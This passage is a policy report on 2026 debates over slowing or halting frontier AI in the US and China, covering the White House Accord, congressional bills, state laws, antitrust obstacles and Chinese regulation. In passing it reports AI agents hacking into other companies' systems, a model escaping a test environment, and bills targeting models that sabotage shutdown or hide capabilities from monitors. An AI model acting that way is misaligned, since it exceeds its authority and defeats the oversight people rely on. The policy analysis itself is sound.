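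Trump points to the police and prosecutors to support the claim that existing powers are enough. "I have a DOJ, I have an FBI," he told *Time*, as quoted in Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). On *60 Minutes*, he said that the Justice Department had phoned the head of a big AI company, who was reportedly doing "something bad with AI", and told him to get ready to go to jail. Trump said the man then changed everything. Trump did not name him or describe the conduct, so outsiders cannot check the story.

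The threat of prosecution might well sway an executive, but training a dangerous model is not a crime. The main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers on purpose, so it is hard to apply to a company whose AI agents broke in without instructions. Prosecution also mostly comes after the harm, too late to prevent the irreversible kind that worries people like Amodei.

The administration has also acted against a company directly. "We shut them down fast," Trump told Fox News, describing an action against Anthropic three months earlier. Yeni Safak took him to mean the decision to brand Anthropic a security risk and bar it from government work, which a federal judge ruled illegal in August. The timing fits better with the export-control suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, when, as Garekar points out, the administration had no AI safety law to use. Either way, the government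 can clearly act against a frontier developer when it wants to. But it does so with powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, used at the president's discretion. Companies can't tell in advance what would trigger them, and a safeguard that depends on the president's judgment lasts only as long as his term.

Trump is least consistent about the harms themselves. A charitable reading is that he regards an AI takeover as fiction and everything short of it as manageable. David Sacks, his first AI czar, has argued something similar since May 2025, when he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but said that the companies were hyping them far beyond the evidence. That position has become harder to maintain since 2025, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents went rogue and hacked into other companies' systems (Hindustan Times, *Multiple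 AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). According to a *New York Times* report, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began doing this.

None of these incidents came close to a takeover, but they show that at least some of the things critics worry about do happen. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. If nothing like that is possible by September 2027, sceptics of a takeover will have a fair point.

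Trump also has an economic reason, which has little to do with China or safety. "We're making a lot of money with that industry," he told *Time*, and he warned that seeking regulation could put American companies out of business. He said that towns that turn data centres away would face poverty and crime, and complained about a large Google facility in Finland. Someone who holds this view would resist a slowdown even if China agreed to one.

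### Sacks and the antitrust problem

Sacks had left the czar's job by September 2026 but still advised the president. In August he had attacked a plan, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, to create a body that would test and approve models before release. Its supporters compared it to FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Sacks replied that the body would answer to the government and was self-regulating only in name. He called it a "DMV for AI", referring to the state motor vehicle offices known for long queues, and predicted that models would wait in line while China won, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). The worry about queues is reasonable, though a test before release would not delay a company's own use of the model.

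On 13 September he took a different position on voluntary slowdowns, writing that if unreleased models frightened the companies, he supported their decision to be responsible, but telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also told them to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic, because a truly damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to enormous lawsuits. The point about lawsuits partly supports his own position, since a company that fears ruinous damages has a reason to be careful without any new law.

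Sacks's and Trump's objections to regulation are hard to reconcile, because the same rule is unlikely to both protect the leading AI companies and bankrupt them. Sacks thinks these companies want rules in order to shut out their rivals. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

Sacks is right that a single company needs no permission to slow down. American law lets a developer train less, release later or stop altogether, and its rivals can normally do the same if they decide independently. But an agreement between them to slow down could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering whether they had any benefits. If three laboratories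 promised one another not to train anything above a certain level until March, their customers would get weaker products and wait longer for them, and the laboratories would face less competition to improve them.

Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, which the society said would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors may not defend such a rule by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and the case for pacing AI development is close to that argument. Executives can go to prison for the worst antitrust violations, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Even a public offer to slow down if a rival does the same carries some risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to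 collude as unlawful in themselves.

This is why Amodei asked Washington for a waiver. Sacks didn't offer one, and his remark about permission implies that the companies don't need one. Altman partly agreed, writing that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin safety work such as independent audits. A company can hire an auditor on its own, but it has no way to ensure that its competitors will wait for the results. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic was postponing its next training run in the same month.

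The government could solve the antitrust problem. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular agreement, although that does not stop private lawsuits. Congress could pass an exemption. The president could also use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting order, which allows him to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Any of these would let companies agree to slow down without the government requiring it, so it is odd that an administration so keen on self-regulation has not taken up the idea.

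### The White House Accord

The administration chose to have the companies make promises instead. On 29 September, Trump hosted a group of technology executives and signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six of them also signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Musk for xAI, and Huang. Nadella, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the head of the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign.

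The signatories committed their companies to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
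2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and to make sure that problems get fixed.

The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards. The signatories agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

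Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord is not legally binding, and according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It sets no standards for who counts as an independent auditor, so a company can pick and pay its own. The audit reports can stay secret, and a board committee that learns of a serious problem is not required to take any particular action.

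The accord is at step 1 on the scale of restriction. Its contents look like step 2, and it would move there if Congress made them compulsory. The promises may still have some indirect legal effect, because a company that advertises independent audits and then skips them could face a claim that it deceived its customers.

Under the accord, only a company's own board could stop a training run. The first layer applies during training, so an auditor might report something alarming halfway through a run, and the committee might decide that stopping was the only remedy. But boards could already stop a run, and the accord sets no level of risk at which they must. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were stricter on this point because they included a conditional promise to stop, though the accord has firmer promises about outside auditors and the board.

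Sacks declared that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, thanks to Trump. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

Trump also signed an order that day telling the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. This is awkward for anyone who wants to ban superintelligence, because in official language that now sounds like a ban on all AI.

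On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates. CNA (2026) reported that each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day the companies are to announce a "roadmap and timeline" (quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026) for technical controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. Minimum standards for internal controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. Unless the companies finish the standards early, they will therefore hire auditors up to a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

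The White House statement after the meeting also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". At the same time, as thezvi noted, the government was joining Amazon, Google, OpenAI and others in urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption.

The meeting took place three days after Amodei and OpenAI published their essays on 30 November, and people from both Anthropic and OpenAI attended. The administration does not appear to have answered either essay. Its reported statement did not mention Amodei's waiting period for new models or OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence.

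## Could Congress or the US states impose a halt?

Congress and the states can act even though Trump refuses to slow AI. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and states can regulate AI companies unless federal law prevents them. By early December 2026, members of both parties had introduced bills to let the government halt a frontier model, and three states had passed frontier AI laws. No halt power had become law at either level.

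### The bills in Congress

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it covers | Power it would create | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Models trained with over 10^26 operations | Compulsory federal testing, with no release for developers that refuse (step 2) | In Senate committee since September 2025 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Bernie Sanders (I), Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Large AI data centres | Stop to construction and upgrades | Sent to Senate committee in March 2026 |
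| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Models trained with over 10^26 operations | Temporary orders against training, release or internal use (step 4) | In House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Systems with over $100 million of computing behind them and $500 million in yearly revenue | Shutdown orders after an incident (step 4) | In House committee |
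| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Superintelligence and "advanced AI" | Permanent ban on the first (step 6), pause on the second (step 5) | Introduced in September 2026 |

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers to let the Energy Department test their models, but they could still release models that did badly. A developer that refused testing could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would not restrict internal use, because it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Its main effect might come later, since the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, within 360 days.

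The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a general halt power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model would have to help with a weapon, commit an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

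The secretary could stop a model for 45 days with a provisional order and then for 90 with a final one, about four and a half months in total. Each renewal of the final order would need a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier, who would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary.

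The word "imminent" suits a model that is about to help someone release a pathogen, but it fits recursive self-improvement badly, because that danger could build up over several generations of models without any one of them being close to causing a disaster. Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so they could not extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less compute.

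The FRONTIER Act would protect developers too. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have to make a written finding and defend it to repeat June's export-control action against Anthropic on those grounds.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its capabilities from monitors, or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people. An appeal would not suspend the order, and defying it could cost $20 million a day. All the measures listed in the bill concern models that are already running, so it is doubtful whether the department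 could stop a training run.

The bill may not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. It adds that the breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased model. The revenue test could create another gap, because a model released this year had no revenue last year. The department could close some of these gaps, since the bill requires it to update its main definitions every year.

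Both bills that would create a power to halt models allow a member of the president's cabinet to use it but do not require it. Congress could therefore pass either bill over Trump's veto and still see no model halted while he was in office.

Sanders and Casar's bill would avoid this problem by making the pause automatic. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they propose to stop advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release it, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

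The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence, which covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could argue that existing models already do. Casar told reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but the definition makes that hard to guarantee. Hawley and Blumenthal's narrower definition requires all three of human-level ability across most tasks, long autonomous operation and the potential for a system to modify itself in ways that escape control.

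The data-centre bill would not restrict training in existing facilities. Its construction ban would end once Congress passed laws on AI safety review, workers, the environment and community approval, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By then, ten House members from both parties had urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

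### The arithmetic after the midterms

The Democrats won 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (including independents such as Sanders who sit with the party), according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans have at least 173 House seats and are favoured to win two Louisiana runoffs on 12 December, so the House will probably split 260 to 175.

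Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. If the president then vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. If every member votes and no Democrat defects, a bill needs this many Republicans:

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
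| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The Senate override is the hardest of these, because it requires the votes of a quarter of Republican senators, while the House override requires those of about a sixth of Republican members. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but they would still have to override the veto.

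A moderate bill seems able to win the support of four Republican senators. Hawley already has one of his own, and Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development slowed, also counts John Kennedy of Louisiana among the Republicans who have led on the issue. Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably attainable. He doubts that a strong bill could survive a veto at today's level of concern, and guesses that overriding one would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. His guess is plausible, but Trump might also sign a bill, since he has not said which guardrails he would veto.

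The new members take office on 3 January 2027. Republicans control both chambers until then, and any bill that hasn't passed by that date will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. Even if he finds the votes, time is short, because the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill. If Congress has adjourned by the end of that period, the president can veto the bill by not signing it.

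AI will also compete with other priorities in the new Congress. Democrats are planning a 100-day agenda on the cost of living and oversight of the administration, according to *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (The Korea Times, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which can help write bills but has no power to advance them.

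### The defence bill

A provision that cannot pass alone can sometimes pass inside a bill that Congress feels it must enact. This is usually the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Party and committee leaders negotiate a final text, and each chamber then votes on it as a whole. A senator who dislikes one provision must decide whether to oppose the entire defence bill, and the president faces the same choice.

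Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Many Republicans who would not normally have opposed him voted to override. A halt power attached to a defence bill could in principle survive a veto in the same way, but the leaders negotiating the text would first have to agree to include it, and they tend to drop anything that might stop the bill from passing.

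This year's AI additions to the defence bill concern exports. The four bills that Lau and colleagues name in the negotiations all deal with chips or chipmaking equipment, and the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader both support adding chip restrictions. A power to order a halt would have a better chance in the next defence bill, which Democratic committee chairs will draft in 2027.

### What voters say

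Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults from April and May 2025, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if capabilities developed more slowly, while 9% chose developing capabilities as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Wiblin gives matching numbers for how many Americans want the government to keep safety rules even if this slows AI down, including almost 80% of Republicans.

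Gallup did not ask about a halt, specify how much slower development would be, or mention China, which is Trump's main argument. Someone who wants companies to protect personal data could choose the same answer as someone who wants training to stop.

The Future of Life Institute's poll on superhuman AI, which surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, came closer to asking about a prohibition. However, the institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its 64% figure combines people who would allow superhuman AI once it was proven safe with people who would never allow it. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026.

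More recent figures are harder to interpret. Wiblin says that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but he gives no sample or date. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll at the midterms, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That figure combines voters angry about electricity bills with those afraid of superintelligence. Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash against the Republicans.

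The polls show that few people, including few Republican voters, want AI to go faster, so a Republican senator who backed a moderate safety law would probably not anger many constituents. The polls are much weaker evidence of whether voters would keep that view once they noticed the downsides of a halt.

### What the state laws can do

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature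 had passed by early June 2026, differs mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

All three laws are at step 2, and none lets an official stop a training run or keep a model off the market. California's comes closest, because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. The state's attorney general could sue a company that had promised to stop at a certain level of danger and then carried on. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised when it went public. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes a justification.

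Legislators in California and New York had voted for stronger measures. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from using or releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general ask a court to stop them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a similar ban on release, but the changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing removed it.

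A state could probably ban the release of a dangerous model within its borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very cramped conditions, even though most of the farms were in other states. A state ban on training would be easier to avoid, because a company could rent computers elsewhere. Wiblin wants California to take big steps as a stopgap until Congress acts. The election may make state action easier, since Democrats now hold 30 governorships and won full control of six more states.

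### The attempt to override the states

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Trump's December 2025 order does not do this by itself, because a president cannot cancel a state statute. His officials have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

Congress could pre-empt the states directly but has so far refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Republican leaders failed to get pre-emption into that year's defence bill. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a smaller version, a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea.

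Their FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It targets the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. The restriction does not list state halt powers, and the Act's emergency procedure binds only federal officials. A state law that let a court block a model might therefore survive, though a developer would almost certainly argue that it conflicted with the federal system.

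Obernolte argues that a single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules, a reasonable concern for a company that would otherwise have to report the same incident to several governments on different deadlines. Lieu accepts pre-emption in principle but would reject a federal law that stopped states from going further. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that moves towards Lieu's position by overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. The bill would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

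Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The House has 260 Democrats, so she would not need him to pass the bill there. But she would need four Republicans in the Senate, and the single national standard was much of what the original bill offered them.

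## What does China say about slowing AI, and what does it restrict?

Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would not do the same. Reporters gave the Chinese government a chance to respond at a regular briefing on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first pacing essay. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

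Guo did not say whether AI should develop faster, slower or at its present speed, but many outlets took the remarks as a refusal to slow AI. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* described them as pushback against calls to slow AI, and the headline of Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* presented China as echoing Trump.

Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* records that the reporter had asked Guo about both the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security. Guo's answer fits the claim about China better. The Global Times translated "fear-mongering" as "spreading threat narratives", and Chinese diplomats have long used phrases like that for foreign warnings about China. Read literally, "vicious competition" fairly describes the race that Amodei wants to slow. Xinhua, the state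 news agency, seems to have noticed the ambiguity. Its afternoon report mentioned only the calls to slow down, while its evening version, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), added Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would endanger the United States.

The next day, Guo said that because AI was developing "at an incredible speed", governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He added that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should take the lead. He still neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace, much as the Biden White House had avoided the question in 2023.

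### The "Cold War playbook"

TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that "Beijing" had called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Only "fearmongering" came from Guo. The harsher phrase, "Cold War playbook", came from *Targeting China's AI*, an editorial in the newspaper Global Times.

The editorial accepted that AI could run out of control and endanger all of humanity. It objected to the order of steps in Amodei's plan, in which democracies would first hold China back to widen their lead and only then negotiate a slowdown with it. It listed three measures as hostile: a ban on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and better protection against the theft of model weights.

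This was a selective but mostly accurate account of the essay. Amodei did ask Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But treating protection against theft as containment is odd. The editorial concluded that the attempt to "control the pace" had "already lost all meaning", which is closer to a rejection than anything Guo said. Even so, the writers argued that a plan excluding China would fail, and did not say that a slowdown including China would be wrong.

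The Global Times is a tabloid published by the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper. The party controls what it prints, so officials must have found its attack on Amodei at least acceptable. But its editors do not make policy, and they are often more combative than China's diplomats. State media have also published the opposite view. In February 2026, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the headline "Better slow than sorry". In it, a *People's Daily* commentator interviews Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about why safety should come first. The editors added that the views were not necessarily those of the newspaper. Given the February interview, the September editorial does not by itself prove that Beijing opposes slowing down. Official documents and leaders' speeches are better evidence.

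### What officials say about losing control

China's diplomatic proposals are mostly about cooperation and access. The government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of the plan's 13 points cover topics such as data, energy, technical standards, and help for poorer countries. The passage on safety recommends risk testing, sharing information about threats, and stricter management of riskier systems, but no pause or cap.

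At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization that Xi later promoted at APEC. Li presented it as a way to coordinate national rules and share technology, and did not suggest that it should inspect or stop developers. Xi kept to this theme when he opened the 2026 conference on 17 July, calling for a "symphony of global cooperation" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). He also said that AI should "always remain under human control" (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*).

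Since 2024, a Chinese national standards committee, TC260, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The first edition said it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, developing self-awareness and competing with humans for control. The second added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

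The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on the day of Guo's first remarks. Its preface describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. This is very close to the worry behind Amodei's essay, but the committee must have drafted most of the text before he published, so it was almost certainly not a reply to him.

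TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation and development the first priority, with preventing risk as both the starting point and the goal. Its framework includes guidelines for developing models but has no legal force. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. In a longer version of the programme on 华侨网 (2026), he argued for a "dynamic balance", with stricter safeguards when developers find higher risks. Amodei's preferred rule for capability thresholds follows the same logic, but he would have an agency enforce it.

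On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's edit of the Reuters report, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July.

### The state security minister's article

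Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service, said the most about AI's dangers of any official. The CAC's magazine published his article online on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen listed six major risks, starting with political security. He worried that "hostile forces" would use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply.

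Chen also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that could endanger China's critical infrastructure, but did not claim anyone had used them against China. He also listed foreign technology controls among AI's risks. Shorouk's *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر* notes that he did not discuss existential risk or the need to slow down. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that he had timed the article to coincide with the American appeals.

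Chen's remedies included tighter security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks, and faster progress on laws covering AI "research, development, application and oversight", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). A law on research and development could in principle cover training. But he also wanted more work on chips and basic software, which would help Chinese companies train larger models. In Cowhig's translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and said China must treat it as a strategic industry. He described innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline requirement.

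A security minister can warn about AI without wanting less of it. If foreign models can find security holes in China's power grid, China could ask everyone to stop building such models, or it could build its own to find the holes first. Chen's article supports the second response much more than the first.

### Plans for more AI

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the "AI Plus" programme in August 2025. According to Cowhig, it covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chen wrote that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026.

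AI Plus mainly concerns the spread of AI rather than building the world's most capable model. A country could freeze its frontier models and still spend years putting existing ones into factories and hospitals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* similarly argues that the American story of a race may misrepresent what China is trying to do. But a freeze would be hard to reconcile with AI Plus's promotion of new foundation models for science and automated research, or with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which aimed for world leadership by 2030.

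The party's recommendations for the current five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, also called for the full implementation of AI Plus and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. *打造智能经济新形态,激发全域性增长潜力* (Zhou Yunjie, Qi Xiangdong and Chen Duan, 2026) reports that AI Plus was one of the most popular topics at the annual legislative session in March 2026. (Zhou heads the appliance maker Haier, which plans to reorganise itself around AI.) In 2024, before the plan began, the state set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, then about $47 billion.

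The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, sees no conflict between safety and the AI industry's growth. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes development as a flywheel and argues that the industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside it. That may be right for fraud or faulty medical advice, where a scandal would put customers off. It is less convincing for loss of control, because the most profitable system may also be the hardest to supervise.

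State support for open-weight models creates another problem, because Beijing cannot recall them after release. Martin reports that analysts see these models partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards abroad, and Chen criticised "closed-source ecosystems". Openness also has safety benefits. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the July attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. But in August, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, so the behaviour that worries Wang is not limited to American models.

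### What Beijing can block

China has had binding rules on AI services for several years, and officials can keep a product off the market. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public faces four main controls.

1. Algorithm filing. Under rules from 2022, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file details of its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of starting. The company explains what the algorithm does and submits an assessment of its own risks.

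2. Security assessment before release. The generative AI rules of August 2023 added this for services of the same kind, which in practice means almost any general chatbot. The company tests its model against official requirements and submits the results, and officials can test the model themselves. The 2024 version of the requirements listed 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A company needed at least 2,000 test questions and had to show that at least 90% of the answers in a sample were acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions that it was supposed to refuse.

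3. Content rules. Providers must prevent illegal output, including anything that incites people to overthrow the state. When they find some, they have to stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Officials can suspend a service if the provider refuses to fix a violation or the case is serious.

4. Rules for human-like services. These took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover AI that imitates a human personality and forms emotional bonds with users. The draft of December 2025 would have made providers watch for emotional dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over when a user talked about suicide.

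The approval system can significantly delay releases. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after it had official approval. Regulators were still writing the rules for much of that time, so a company applying today might wait less. For public services, the system in effect gives the government halt power (step 4) at the release stage, a power that neither Congress nor any US state has created.

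None of these controls can readily stop a training run. The 2023 rules require companies to obtain training data lawfully, but they exempt research and any service that the public in mainland China cannot use. They set no training-compute threshold. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a very large model and use it internally to build the next one without a security assessment. If the laboratory only published the weights, it might not count as providing a service.

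The assessments are also a poor measure of catastrophic risk. Regulators designed them mainly to catch illegal speech, discrimination, privacy violations and commercial misconduct, so a model could answer political questions acceptably and still be very good at breaking into computers.

Newer measures address dangers closer to those Amodei describes. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. The Standard reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over decisions. China has also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, expects to be the world's first. China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

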